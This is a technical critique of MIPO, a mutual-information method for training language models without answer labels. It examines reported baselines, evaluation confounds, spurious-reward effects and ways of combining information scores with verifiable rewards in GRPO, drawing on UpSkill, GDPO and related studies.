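According to the caption of their results table, Nam and colleagues report results for the best-scoring way of choosing rejected responses. But the accuracy figures for all four smaller models match those for reshuffled negatives, even in some cases where new responses to random questions scored higher. MIPO and SFT therefore trained on the same responses. MIPO scored 9.8 points higher than SFT for Llama 1B and 8.3 points higher for Qwen 1.5B, so its gains did not come merely from extra training on the same text.

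Part of MIPO's lead over SFT exists because SFT lowered the average for all five models. Qwen 1.5B lost 13 points on ARC-Easy. In theory, fine-tuning a model on unlimited random samples of its own output should change nothing, because the model's own distribution already has the lowest possible loss on them. The damage must come from the limited number of samples, how the researchers drew them, or other details of training. For Qwen 1.5B, 5.7 points of MIPO's lead reflect this damage, and only 2.6 are an improvement over the untrained model.

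SFT and MIPO also differ in their loss functions. MIPO uses DPO, which penalises movement away from the reference model, and this penalty alone might prevent some of the harm. Ordinary SFT has no such penalty. In a control for the personalisation experiments, DPO did no better than SFT when the rejected responses were random characters, which provided no meaningful contrast. Nam and colleagues did not run that control on questions with known answers.

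Replacing reshuffled negatives with new responses to random questions made little difference for three of the four models that Nam and colleagues compared. But Llama 1B's accuracy on SVAMP was 52.2% with the new responses, compared with 60.1% with reshuffled negatives, and so about the same as before training. The same row of their table lists a mean of 27.33 and a standard deviation of 1.26 for both GSM8K and ARC-Challenge. This may be a copying error, probably in the ARC-Challenge entry, because the same training raised the model's ARC-Easy score by 9 points. The SVAMP result suggests that the largest gain in the main table depends partly on how the researchers chose the negatives.

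### Does MIPO match verifiable rewards?

Nam and colleagues report that MIPO often matches training with verifiable rewards and occasionally exceeds it. Their results are more favorable than that, with MIPO having the higher average for four of the five models. But training with verifiable rewards made models less accurate in half of the 20 combinations. On GSM8K it lowered the scores of four models, including Qwen 3B, which fell from 84.5% to 69.8%.

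Rewarding correct answers should not normally make a model lose 15 points, so the drop is more likely to reflect a badly tuned algorithm than a limit on what verifiable rewards can achieve. Nam and colleagues tried three learning rates for DPO and SFT but report no such search for PPO. They also collected only eight responses per batch, which makes each update noisy, and used a KL penalty of just 0.001. With their other PPO baseline, which used a judge that could see the correct answer, Llama 1B's score on GSM8K also fell, from 22.0% to 10.7%.

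Verifiable rewards gave their clearest gains on ARC with the two smallest models:

| Model and test | Before training | MIPO | Verifiable rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, ARC-Easy | 44.0 | 51.9 | 66.2 |
| Llama 1B, ARC-Challenge | 33.2 | 39.5 | 43.3 |
| Qwen 1.5B, ARC-Easy | 79.0 | 82.3 | 86.7 |
| Qwen 1.5B, ARC-Challenge | 63.6 | 65.9 | 69.1 |

MIPO achieved between a third and two-thirds of those gains. This is notable for a method that uses no answers, but it does not suggest that the two kinds of training are equivalent. A fair test would require tuning PPO as carefully as DPO and first confirming that verifiable rewards improve each model.

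### Generic answers, bad formatting and low starting scores

The simplest explanation for MIPO's gains is that the models gave fewer generic responses. As in the example with 1,000 questions, removing these raises accuracy even if the signal scores right and wrong solutions equally. Llama 1B's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 22.0% to 29.5%. To explain the whole rise this way, about a quarter of its responses before training would have to be generic, assuming the rest were unique to their questions. Qwen 7B already answered 93.5% of the problems correctly, so at most 6.5% of its responses could be generic failures. This would explain why the gains are largest for the weakest model.

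Llama 1B's starting scores are suspiciously low. Nam and colleagues measured 22.0% on GSM8K and 33.2% on ARC-Challenge before training, while Meta reports 44.4% and 59.4% for the same model. Even after MIPO, the model reached only 29.5% and 39.5%. Some of the gain may therefore be a partial recovery of ability that the model already had but did not show in their evaluation. Llama 3B also started below Meta's figures, by 7 points on GSM8K and 10 on ARC-Challenge.

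Papers in this field often report starting scores that are too low. In the essay *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call Into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims* (2025), Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven widely discussed papers on reinforcement learning, three of them about rewards based on a model's own confidence. Most reported much lower starting scores than official or standardised evaluations of the same models. In several cases, the trained model scored lower than the untrained model when the latter was properly evaluated. The essay lists answer formats, parsing, sampling temperature and output length limits among the possible causes.

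In *Same Answer, New Box*, Lyu (2026) measured how much of the gain from training can come from answer format alone. A program called an answer extractor usually finds the answer in a model's output, and some extractors look only inside a box that the model is supposed to draw around it. Lyu took four 7-billion-parameter models that other researchers had trained on mathematics with verifiable rewards, and compared each with its base model on multiple-choice questions. He scored the same outputs twice, with published extractors and with one that also accepted answers in ordinary text. On ARC-Challenge, one model's gain fell from 30.6 points to 9.8 with the more permissive extractor. Across all comparisons with a clear gain, format accounted for 82% of the improvement.

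That share depends on the model and the extractor. It was about 2% for a 32-billion-parameter model trained with a different method. On ARC-Challenge, the same outputs showed a gain of 30.6 points with one public extractor and 1 point with another. Lyu studied verifiable rewards, so his figures do not directly apply to MIPO, but anyone with MIPO's stored outputs could repeat his test.

MIPO may not have taught format directly. After reshuffling, the chosen and rejected responses are the same texts, so they contain exactly the same proportion of badly formatted answers. MIPO's optimum makes bad formatting rarer only if badly formatted responses are less specific to their questions. This could happen if, for example, a small model sometimes copied one of the eight worked examples that appear in every mathematics prompt.

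If this explanation is right, the gain should disappear when researchers count only answers that address the question and use an extractor that can parse all of them. Gains should also be small for models that start with few such failures. Qwen 1.5B is a partial counterexample because it started at 65.5% on GSM8K, close to the 66.2% another group reported for it, and still gained 5.5 points. This suggests that an unusually low starting score was not the only cause, although 5.5 points is only 11 problems.

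### Sharpening

MIPO may also have raised the probability of each model's most likely answer, as its optimum can do when answers are single letters. If that answer is usually right, accuracy rises even though the model has learned nothing about the subject.

Nam and colleagues found a change of this kind on ARC. After MIPO, the entropy of each model's probabilities over the answer options was lower on questions the model answered correctly, which they present as greater confidence in correct answers. But sharpening would also make a model more confident when it was wrong, so a useful comparison would show whether the gap in confidence between right and wrong answers had widened.

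A policy's entropy can fall even when the reward is uninformative. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reports that, with a common form of reinforcement learning, training on random rewards mainly changes the policy's entropy.

If sharpening is the cause, pass@k should not improve for large k, and the untrained model should match the trained one by taking a majority vote over several samples. With single-letter answers, always choosing the most probable letter would give the same accuracy before and after sharpening. Nam and colleagues report only final-answer accuracy, so their results do not show whether sharpening is the cause.

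### Learning from the difference between two weak responses

MIPO's gains may come less from mutual information than from training on pairs of responses. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison et al., 2025) proposes that a model can learn from the difference in quality between two responses even when neither is better than what it already produces. The chosen response must be better than the rejected one in some informative way, but fine-tuning on the chosen response alone may be useless or harmful.

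In one experiment, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters wrote an average of 5.9 bold section headings per response. Fine-tuning on responses with three headings reduced the average to 4.4. But DPO raised it to 81.1 when the chosen response in each pair had three headings and the rejected one had two, because the model learned to write more headings. When both responses had three headings, DPO barely changed the average, which was 6.1.

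Another experiment resembles MIPO more closely. For the same prompts, Geng and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B write the chosen responses and a 3-billion-parameter model from a related release write the rejected ones. They then trained the larger model on these pairs and on two comparison datasets. The scores are averages over eight benchmarks.

| Training of Llama 3.1 8B | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 63.9 |
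| SFT on its own responses | 62.7 |
| DPO, own response over the smaller model's | 64.3 |
| DPO, smaller model's response over its own | 63.2 |

As in MIPO, fine-tuning on the model's own responses hurt performance, and contrasting them with worse responses improved it slightly. The rejected responses answered the same prompts, so the contrast did not come from mutual information between prompts and responses.

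Larger gains came from other pairings. Geng and colleagues trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open model, to prefer the answers of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to those of a 1-billion-parameter one. Its GSM8K score rose from 76.0% to 81.5%, although both Llama models scored lower than Tülu, one slightly and the other much lower. The gains increased with the difference in quality up to about 0.55 on a five-point scale and then levelled off. Two datasets in which a very large model's answers were preferred to those of somewhat smaller models made Tülu worse, so a difference in quality is not always enough.

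The hypothesis could explain MIPO's results because an answer to the right question is usually better than an answer to a different one. But Geng and colleagues' theory suggests that this contrast may be less useful than it looks. They analyse a linear classifier, called the student, that learns to prefer the labels of one teacher to those of a worse one. Each classifier is a direction in space, and its accuracy depends on the angle between that direction and the true one. The condition for improvement, in their notation, is

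(α_c − α_r)(1 − α₀²) − α₀⟨e₀, e_c − e_r⟩ > 0.

Here α₀, α_c and α_r are the cosines of the angles that the student, the better teacher and the worse teacher make with the truth. The vectors e₀, e_c and e_r are their errors, the parts of their directions perpendicular to the truth. The first term is the benefit from the difference between the teachers. The second is the harm if that difference reinforces the student's existing errors.

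MIPO's chosen responses come from the model itself, which corresponds to using the student as the better teacher. Setting α_c = α₀ and e_c = e₀ simplifies the condition to

α₀s > α_r,

where s is the cosine of the angle between the student and the worse teacher. If the worse teacher has nothing in common with either the student or the truth, both sides are zero and the guarantee disappears. The student improves when the worse teacher resembles it mainly in its mistakes. With α₀ = 0.8 and s = 0.6, for example, α_r must be below 0.48.

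Although a language model is far more complicated than a linear classifier, the classifier result agrees with the calculation from MIPO's formula, in which accuracy rises most when many questions share the same mistakes. In both cases, the rejected responses help by showing faults that the model should drop.

If the delta learning hypothesis explains the gains, using a smaller model's answers to the same questions as the rejected responses should work about as well as using MIPO's rejected responses, and swapping the chosen and rejected responses should hurt performance. MIPO should also work with only the pairs whose chosen answer is wrong, if a wrong answer to the right question is still closer to a good answer than a response to a different question is.

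### Gains from rewards unrelated to correctness

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports several experiments, including the one with random rewards mentioned earlier. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. The model scored 49.4% before this training.

| Reward | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| Agreement with the most common of 64 sampled answers | 27.1 |
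| Agreement with a wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Random | 21.4 |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 |

The random reward gave each response a 1 or a 0 with equal probability. Shao and colleagues attribute much of its effect to the model's existing tendency to write Python code as part of its reasoning, though it had no way to run the code. Before training, 65% of its responses included such code, and those responses were more often correct. Training on random rewards raised the share to more than 90%. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15 points without any training.

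The habit spread because GRPO uses clipping, which limits how much one update can change a token's probability. Random rewards would otherwise push the policy in no particular direction on average, but clipping tends to make them reinforce what the model already does often. When Shao and colleagues removed clipping, their main runs did not reproduce the gain, though some runs with other random seeds improved or got worse by chance.

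Other researchers dispute this explanation. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the gains to contamination, meaning that the model had probably seen the test problems before. Gupta and Joshi report that, given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of the problems, and Llama 3.1 8B for 3.8%. On an uncontaminated benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. Gupta and Joshi also cite a third view, that the bias from clipping is too small to matter and the gains depend on the strength of the model. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) proposes more generally that random updates can make useful behaviour more accessible if the starting model can already produce it from the information in the prompt.

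These results do not apply directly to MIPO. DPO has no clipping step, and MIPO's largest gain was for a Llama model, whereas random rewards have mostly helped Qwen models. MIPO also started from instruction-tuned models, and in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, random rewards barely improved the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The known random-reward effect is therefore unlikely to explain the whole pattern, but training could still have strengthened some other useful habit unrelated to the signal.

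The lay summary of *Spurious Rewards* at the 2026 machine learning conference ICML recommended that researchers routinely include meaningless rewards as a control. The equivalent for MIPO would be to take two of the model's responses to the same question and pick the chosen one by coin toss. The chosen and rejected responses would then have the same distribution, so the ratio P/Q in DPO's optimum would be 1 and the best policy would be the reference model. Any consistent gain would have to come from a side effect of training.

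### Separating the explanations

One experiment could test several of these explanations. Researchers would keep the model and questions the same and change only the rejected responses, except in the coin-toss control, where the chosen responses would change too. The table shows when each possible cause should produce a gain.

| Rejected response | Specificity to the question | Any difference in quality | Side effects of DPO |
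|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, different question | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Smaller model, same question | No clear reason | Yes | Yes |
| Same model, same question, chosen by coin toss | No | No | Yes |

Researchers could separate the remaining explanations by changing how they score the outputs. Using a second answer extractor would reveal gains due to format, and sampling many attempts per question would reveal sharpening. Using the full GSM8K test set of 1,319 problems would reduce the standard error at 70% accuracy from 3.2 percentage points to 1.3. Since GSM8K has been public since 2021, the test should also include problems written after the models' training data ends.

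## Online reinforcement learning with the signal alone and with external rewards

MIPO learns only from text that the reference model wrote before training began. A policy trained online can discover text that the reference model would rarely write, so it has more room both to improve and to exploit faults in the reward.

Wu (2021), in *Reinforced Natural Language Interfaces via Entropy Decomposition*, combined the signal with an external reward in an older kind of system. Wu trained two agents to play a game in which a speaker described one of two images and a listener had to pick it out. Both earned a reward for a correct choice. The speaker also earned a reward for the mutual information between its message and the listener's choice, computed word by word as the KL divergence between the listener's choice probabilities before and after reading the word. When colour was enough to tell the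 images apart, the word "purple" scored 6.85, while most other words in the message scored below 1.

The speaker had learned from human descriptions to name colours but not positions, and it learned to give positions as well when trained with the information reward. It performed best when trained on both the information reward and the game's own reward. Training on the information reward without the game's reward gave the worst results, below those of a speaker that had learned only from human descriptions. Wu explains that a message can carry a lot of information about the listener's choice even when it leads the listener to the wrong image.

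### MIPO's online baselines

Nam and colleagues ran two comparable tests on language models, using PPO on their personalisation tasks. In the first, the whole reward for a response y to a prompt x and user context c was

log π(y|x,c) − log π(y|x),

where π is the policy in training. In the second, a judge scored the response from 1 to 5 for how well it suited the user, and the reward was that score plus α times the expression above. They do not report the value of α. The judge was a frozen copy of the model in training, so that no method could learn from a larger model.

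The table shows win rates in per cent, averaged over the three datasets, with ties again counting as wins. The MIPO column uses scores from the paper's later version, which are slightly higher for three of the models than in the first version.

| Model | Prompting | Information alone | Judge alone | Judge plus information | MIPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 76.6 | 78.6 | 73.6 | 77.7 | 89.3 |
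| Llama 3B | 79.4 | 78.6 | 86.9 | 82.9 | 89.5 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 47.3 | 36.3 | 34.5 | 37.1 | 71.2 |
| Qwen 3B | 62.9 | 63.3 | 65.5 | 66.1 | 71.7 |
| Qwen 7B | 69.0 | 68.6 | 73.4 | 76.3 | 71.4 |

Online training on mutual information alone barely changed the scores of four models and lowered Qwen 1.5B's by 11 points compared with prompting. MIPO scored higher than this method with every model on every dataset. It also beat online training with the combined reward in 12 of 15 cases. The exceptions were the three datasets with the 7B model, where the combined reward scored higher than every other method.

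That lead comes from a single training run. If the test sets had the sizes inferred earlier, then out of 478 comparisons the combination won 15 more than the judge alone and 24 more than MIPO. The first difference could easily be due to chance, and the second is only a little more convincing. Nam and colleagues later trained a 70-billion-parameter model with MIPO, but they compared it only with prompting, so nobody knows whether the combination's lead would grow with model size.

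Adding the information term to the judge's score raised the average for four of the five models, which is mildly encouraging. But Llama 3B and Qwen 3B have identical Community Alignment scores and standard deviations for each of the two information methods, so one model's figures are probably a copying error.

The judge's quality may explain why the combination did well only at 7B. As a judge, Qwen 7B scored the response a person had chosen above the rejected one 64% of the time on Community Alignment and 72% of the time on PRISM. Llama 1B did so only 6% and 37% of the time, and on Community Alignment it gave most responses the same low score. A constant score provides no training signal, so a small model's combined reward may have been mostly the information term plus noise. The 7B policy also had an advantage because the training judge's instructions were almost word for word those of the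 evaluation judge, a larger Qwen model, so the policy was trained on nearly the same criteria used to evaluate it.

PPO did poorly with mutual information as its only reward, and Nam and colleagues take this as support for scoring with a frozen reference model. But PPO differed from MIPO in two ways. It used the current policy's probabilities and learned online, while MIPO used the reference model's probabilities and learned from fixed pairs. SAMI's loss also uses the probabilities of the model being trained, yet in the later version of the paper its averages are within about a point of MIPO's for four of the five models, so a score that changes during training is not enough to explain PPO's results. The PPO settings, which also seem to have harmed training on verifiable rewards, may matter just as much. Running PPO with log ref(y|x,c) − log ref(y|x) as the reward would separate the two changes.

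### Information about preferences, added to reward models

In their work on preference vectors, Xie and colleagues more cleanly compared an external reward with the same reward plus an information term. Their policy receives a prompt and a weight for each of several goals, such as 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.2 for harmlessness. It writes two responses, and a separate reward model for each goal picks the better one. The policy learns from these choices through an online form of DPO, with each goal's loss multiplied by its weight.

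The information term compares a response's probability under the weights used to generate it with its probability under another, randomly drawn set. The gradient passes only through the second probability, so the update makes the response less likely under the randomly drawn weights. Nam and colleagues' objection to a moving score is weaker here. In their PPO baseline, a policy could raise its score by lowering a response's probability when no context is given, a case personalised users never encounter. With the information term, the randomly drawn weights are the right weights for another user, so lowering the response's probability under them changes what that user receives.

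When the information term's weight is zero, the method is the same as an existing one, MO-ODPO. On safety prompts with Alpaca-7B, adding the term raised the average match between the requested weights and the resulting scores from 0.82 to 1.01, and reduced the spread of scores under the same weights from 0.62 to 0.29. The improvements were smaller with Qwen3-8B on dialogues balancing helpfulness and harmlessness, where the match rose from 0.64 to 0.68 and the spread fell from 0.57 to 0.52. Reward models supplied these scores too, so the results show better control over what reward models measure, but not whether people would notice the difference. The signal should help most on this kind of task, because a good response is supposed to change with the context.

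### UpSkill's strategy labels

*UpSkill* is the most detailed study of an information reward combined with a checker, but the information concerns a strategy label and not the prompt. The two quantities even pull in opposite directions on one point:

I(Y;X) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

I(Y;Z|X) = H(Y|X) − H(Y|X,Z)

Here Z is the label, and H(Y|X) is the variety of responses to a given prompt. Making responses depend on the prompt tends to reduce that variety, while making them depend on the label tends to increase it, so a gain in *UpSkill* is not evidence that the prompt-response signal works online.

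The extra variety is meant to raise pass@k. If a model assigns probability 0.7 to "yes" being the correct answer, its best policy for a single attempt is to answer "yes" every time, but then five attempts are no better than one. Training on correctness encourages this repetition, and the label is supposed to counteract it by giving each attempt a different approach.

For each question x, the method draws a number z from 1 to 5 and puts "Strategy z" in front of the question. The policy writes a group of responses to that combination. Each response earns a correctness reward from the checker plus a weight α times

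Σₜ log [π(yₜ|x, z, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) / ((1/5) Σ_z′ π(yₜ|x, z′, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁))].

The sum is the token-by-token score described earlier, and GRPO trains the policy on the total reward. At test time, the policy answers each question once under each label. Pass@5 counts a question as solved if any of the five answers is right, and pass@1 is the average accuracy of the five answers.

### What the lemma guarantees

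Giving attempts different accuracies can raise the chance that at least one is correct, even if their average accuracy stays the same. If the base model solves a problem half the time, two independent attempts include a correct one 75% of the time. If the two attempts instead use strategies that succeed 80% and 20% of the time, the average is the same, but the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.2 × 0.8, or 84%.

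*UpSkill* formalizes this as a lemma with two assumptions. The first is that the response distributions of the k strategies average to exactly the base model's distribution. The second is that each strategy's accuracy differs from the base model's by at least η times the total variation distance between their response distributions. This distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no responses in common.

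Let G be the share of the possible improvement in pass@k that the strategies achieve, so that G is 1 if pass@k rises all the way to 100%. The first step of the proof shows that G is at least 1 − exp(−kV/2), where V is the variance of the strategies' accuracies. The second assumption converts mutual information into variance, which gives

1 − exp(−kη²I²/2φ²) ≤ G ≤ 1 − exp(−kI/4(1 − u)²),

where I is the mutual information between label and response, φ is k log k/(k − 1), and u is the accuracy of the best strategy.

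The guarantee depends heavily on η. With five strategies, one nat of information and a best accuracy of 50%, the upper bound is 99%. The lower bound is 14% if η is 0.5, but only 0.6% if η is 0.1. η is likely to be small when strategies differ mainly in formatting or language. The upper bound is informative when I is close to zero, because a policy that ignores the label cannot gain from it. Over most of the range, though, the lemma allows either a large improvement or almost none.

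The first assumption also fails in the main GSM8K runs, which had no KL penalty to keep the average near the base model. Average accuracy changed considerably in those runs, so the lemma does not explain all of the gain in pass@5.

### A small arithmetic task

The first experiment used a two-layer transformer with a vocabulary of 15 symbols. Given three digits, the model had to combine two of them with an operator to produce the third. For 3, 4 and 7, both 3 + 4 and 7 − 4 are correct. After 100 steps of ordinary supervised training, the model had a pass@1 of 0.313 and a pass@5 of 0.665. It then went through 2,000 steps of GRPO.

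With correctness as the only reward, pass@1 and pass@5 both finished at 0.793. The outputs had become nearly deterministic, so extra attempts didn't help. With the information term, pass@5 reached 0.897, but pass@1 was only 0.390. Outputs under different labels now favoured different operators, and those under one label used only division and remainders with large numbers. That strategy often fails but occasionally solves a problem that the others don't.

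A later comparison weakens the case for the information term. Neither of those runs had a KL penalty. When the researchers added a small one to training on correctness alone, pass@1 rose to 0.908 and pass@5 to 0.940, both higher than with the information reward and no penalty. The KL penalty, a standard safeguard, had therefore fixed the lack of variety more simply. With this starting model, adding the information term to the KL penalty lowered the best pass@5 in every setting.

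The mutual information term was more useful with a weaker starting model, which had only 50 steps of supervised training. In one setting with a KL penalty, it raised pass@5 from 0.793 to 0.870, though pass@1 fell from 0.779 to 0.457. In another, with a smaller weight and larger groups, pass@5 rose from 0.857 to 0.893 and pass@1 from 0.833 to 0.860. The researchers had expected a weaker model to benefit more because it has more room to improve.

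### UpSkill on GSM8K

In the main experiments, the researchers trained three language models on 2,000 GSM8K problems and tested them on 500. They trained only LoRA adapters, which are small sets of weights added to each model. The table lists accuracy in per cent. R1 stands for the 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek's R1. Training for the row with a KL penalty used no correctness reward.

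| Reward | Qwen 7B, pass@1 | Qwen 7B, pass@5 | Llama 8B, pass@1 | Llama 8B, pass@5 | R1, pass@1 | R1, pass@5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 53.4 | 86.0 | 77.0 | 90.4 | 31.2 | 70.4 |
| Correctness | 58.5 | 89.8 | 84.2 | 93.2 | 36.2 | 75.6 |
| Information | 61.6 | 91.2 | 75.2 | 91.2 | 21.8 | 62.0 |
| Information, KL penalty | 55.0 | 90.0 | 77.6 | 92.8 | 30.2 | 71.2 |
| Correctness and information | 64.7 | 93.0 | 78.0 | 94.0 | 20.4 | 60.6 |

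For Qwen, pass@5 rose by 3.8 points with the correctness reward, 5.2 with the mutual information reward and 7.0 with both. The corresponding gains for Llama were 2.8, 0.8 and 3.6 points. The distilled R1 model gained 5.2 points with the correctness reward but lost 8.4 with the mutual information reward and 9.8 with both.

Comparing the combined reward with correctness alone is the fairest way to measure what information adds. For Llama, adding information raised pass@5 by 0.8 points, or four questions, but lowered pass@1 by 6.2 points, so correctness alone is clearly better for someone who wants a single answer. For Qwen, it raised pass@5 by 3.2 points and pass@1 by 6.2. The standard error of each pass@5 figure is about 1.3 points, so Qwen's pass@5 gain is suggestive at best.

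Oddly, Qwen improved more with the information reward alone than with the correctness reward alone, even on pass@1. Its low starting score may be part of the reason. Nam and colleagues measured 93.5% on GSM8K for an instruction-tuned Qwen model of the same size, using eight worked examples, whereas *UpSkill* gave no examples and started at 53.4%. A model that starts that low can improve by finishing its answers properly. Only the runs with an information reward put the strategy label in the prompt, so testing the original model with the label would be a useful control.

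The runs that used mutual information as the reward, with a KL penalty, come closest to the lemma's conditions. Average accuracy stayed within two points of the original for all three models, while pass@5 rose by 4.0, 2.4 and 0.8 points. This is the pattern the lemma predicts, and training required no correct answers. Raising the sampling temperature also makes attempts differ, without further training, and would be a natural baseline.

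The timing also provides some evidence. The policies usually learned to raise the information score suddenly, within about 250 steps. In the two runs examined, more than 60% of the final improvement came during that period.

### Failed runs and other tasks

The results above leave out many runs. The researchers tried four settings of the combined reward on each model and evaluated only the runs in which correctness improved and the information score rose above zero. Three of four runs qualified for Qwen, and one of four for each of the other models. In four of the 12 runs, accuracy over the last 100 training steps was below 20%, and in two of those it was zero. The runs with correctness alone were selected in a similar way, which makes the comparison fairer, but the table still shows the results of successful runs rather than typical ones.

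Training on the mutual information reward alone, without a KL penalty, often collapsed. The researchers used the last checkpoint before the collapse, step 200 for Llama and step 800 for Qwen. The reward didn't require labels, but somebody had to notice when the outputs went wrong, because gibberish can raise the information score.

The gains also did not carry over to programming. On HumanEval, a set of short Python tasks, Qwen's best pass@5 was 82.9% with or without the information reward. Llama fell from 72.6% before training to 68.3% after training on both rewards, while its best run on correctness alone stayed at 72.6%. Increasing the number of labels to 10 or 20 did not raise pass@5 on GSM8K, perhaps because most school problems have only one or two sensible solutions. Rewarding differences in meaning, measured from numerical representations of whole responses, often made training unstable.

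### Three ways to combine rewards

Most of these experiments add the rewards: total reward = correctness + α × information. In GRPO, the effect of α depends on the other responses in the group, because it subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly the update raises or lowers each response's probability.

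Suppose the policy writes four responses to a hard question, and all of them are wrong. Their information scores are 6, 5, 3 and 2 nats. With a weight of α = 1, the mean is 4 and the standard deviation is 1.58, so the advantages are 1.26, 0.63, −0.63 and −1.26. With α = 0.1, the rewards are 0.6, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Their mean and standard deviation are ten times smaller too, so the advantages are the same. Reducing the weight therefore does not weaken the update, which depends entirely on the information scores.

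The second row of the table shows this case. In the rows below it, the third response is correct and receives a correctness reward of 1.

| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Response 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information score | 6 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Advantage, all wrong, any positive α | 1.26 | 0.63 | −0.63 | −1.26 |
| Advantage, response 3 correct, α = 0 | −0.58 | −0.58 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| Advantage, response 3 correct, α = 0.1 | −0.12 | −0.37 | 1.61 | −1.12 |
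| Advantage, response 3 correct, α = 1 | 1.18 | 0.51 | −0.17 | −1.52 |

With α = 0.1, the correct response still gets by far the largest advantage, but with α = 1, training makes it less probable and favours two wrong responses. *Decomposer* (2026), a paper on converting music into programs, notes more generally that when rewards are added before normalisation, the one that varies most can dominate. An information score that ranges over several nats easily outweighs a correctness reward of 0 or 1.

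Choosing a small α solves the problem in mixed groups but not in groups where every answer is wrong, which are common on hard questions. A policy that solves a question 10% of the time will get all eight of eight attempts wrong 43% of the time. Ordinary GRPO learns nothing from such a group, because every reward is the same. With the information term, α cancels and the group produces an update as large as any other, based on a score that doesn't test correctness. α also cancels when every answer is right, though there the score can only favour one correct answer over another. *UpSkill* reports the same cancellation in its runs on information alone, noting that any nonzero weight would have worked.

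Leaving out the division by the standard deviation restores the effect of the weight α. At α = 0.1, the advantages in the all-wrong group would then be 0.2, 0.1, −0.1 and −0.2. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) instead normalises each reward separately within the group, multiplies the results by their weights and then adds them. In the all-wrong group, correctness then contributes zero and information contributes α times the advantages in the table.

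As its last step, GDPO rescales the advantages across the whole batch, so α would cancel again only if no group in the batch varied in correctness. But separate normalisation stretches small differences, so information scores of 6.01, 6.00 and 5.99 would count as much as scores of 8, 6 and 4, which is a disadvantage when the score is noisy.

Liu and colleagues tested their method, GDPO, with other kinds of rewards. On mathematics problems with one reward for accuracy and one for keeping responses short, GDPO gave up to 6.3% higher accuracy than GRPO on AIME, a competition exam. GRPO's correctness reward began to fall after about 400 steps. On a task that involved calling software tools, GRPO without the division learned to make correct calls as well as GDPO did, but never learned the required format.

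A second way to combine rewards is gating, in which one reward counts only if another passes a threshold. Here, a response would receive its information score only if its answer were correct. If every response in a group is wrong, all rewards are equal and the group causes no update. If exactly one is correct, the advantages are the same as with correctness alone. The information score therefore matters only when a group has at least two correct responses. The score should not go below zero, or a correct response with a very negative score could receive less reward than a wrong one.

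Liu and colleagues recommend gating when one goal is much easier than the other, since a policy may optimize the easy goal however the two are weighted. They report that gating improved performance on the priority goal more than a larger weight did. An information score seems to be an easy goal, given how suddenly the *UpSkill* policies learned to raise it. But gating discards the information reward on the hardest questions, where the policy can't learn from the checker either, and it makes that reward unusable without a checker.

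The third option is annealing, which changes the weight during training. A run might start with a large α, to move the policy away from generic responses, and gradually reduce it to zero so that only correctness matters at the end. This matches the theory that information can prepare a policy for a later reward. But with ordinary GRPO on a weighted sum, the weight cancels in all-wrong groups. Their advantages would be the same at α = 0.001 as at α = 1, and the information term would disappear abruptly when α reached zero. Annealing therefore needs one of the changes that stop the weight from cancelling.

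### A frozen prompt score beside a checker

None of these experiments adds the frozen score that MIPO favours to a verifiable reward. The reward would be

r(x,y) + α log [ref(y|x)/ref(y)],

where r is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The reference model would estimate ref(y) by scoring each response under a sample of other prompts, which takes extra computation but no extra writing. No published test of this combination on text alone has come to light.

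The KL-penalised optimum gives an idea of what to expect. It is proportional to

ref(y|x) × exp(r(x,y)/β) × [ref(y|x)/ref(y)]^(α/β).

In the earlier example with 1,000 questions, the correct solution, the wrong one and "I don't know" started with probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. At β = 1, rewarding correctness alone changes these to about 0.54, 0.33 and 0.13. Adding the information term with α = 1 gives 0.62, 0.38 and almost zero, but leaves the ratio of correct to wrong solutions the same. At β = 0.1, rewarding correctness alone already makes the correct solution more than 99.9% probable, so adding the information term changes almost nothing.

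So if the combination helps, it should speed up learning rather than improve the final policy on questions the checker covers. On a harder question, the policy might give the correct solution with probability 0.01, wrong solutions specific to the question with probability 0.29, and "I don't know" with probability 0.70. Eight attempts would then include a correct one only 8% of the time. If the information score removed "I don't know" and left the other proportions alone, the correct solution's probability would rise to 0.033. Eight attempts would include it 24% of the time, so the checker would have a correct solution to reward three times as often. Until the checker rewarded one, however, the policy would give confident wrong answers 97% of the time.

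The closest existing experiment uses images. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning*, examined 200 mistakes by a model that had learned from checked answers with GRPO, and found that two-thirds came from misreading the image. They then added a term that rewards the policy for giving its response a higher probability with the full image than with most of the image hidden (for example, 60%). This term resembles the conditional PMI between response and image given the question, with the masked image used in place of an average over images.

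Compared with GRPO on the same data, average accuracy over all the benchmarks rose from 47.9% to 49.9% for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 58.8% to 61.7% for a 7-billion-parameter one. The improvement was larger on questions that depend heavily on the picture, such as a counting test where the 7B model went from 73.9% to 89.8%. The largest overall gain, from 55.0% to 63.2%, came with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that has no KL penalty against a reference model. The DAPO baseline collapsed late in training, which exaggerates the difference.

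This reward uses the current policy's probabilities and has no upper limit. Wang and colleagues warn that a policy can exploit it until performance collapses. Entropy typically rose when this happened, both with and without the full image, so they added penalties on both entropies. They also made the information term a separate part of the training objective, outside the normalised reward, so that normalisation does not change its weight even when every answer in a group is wrong.

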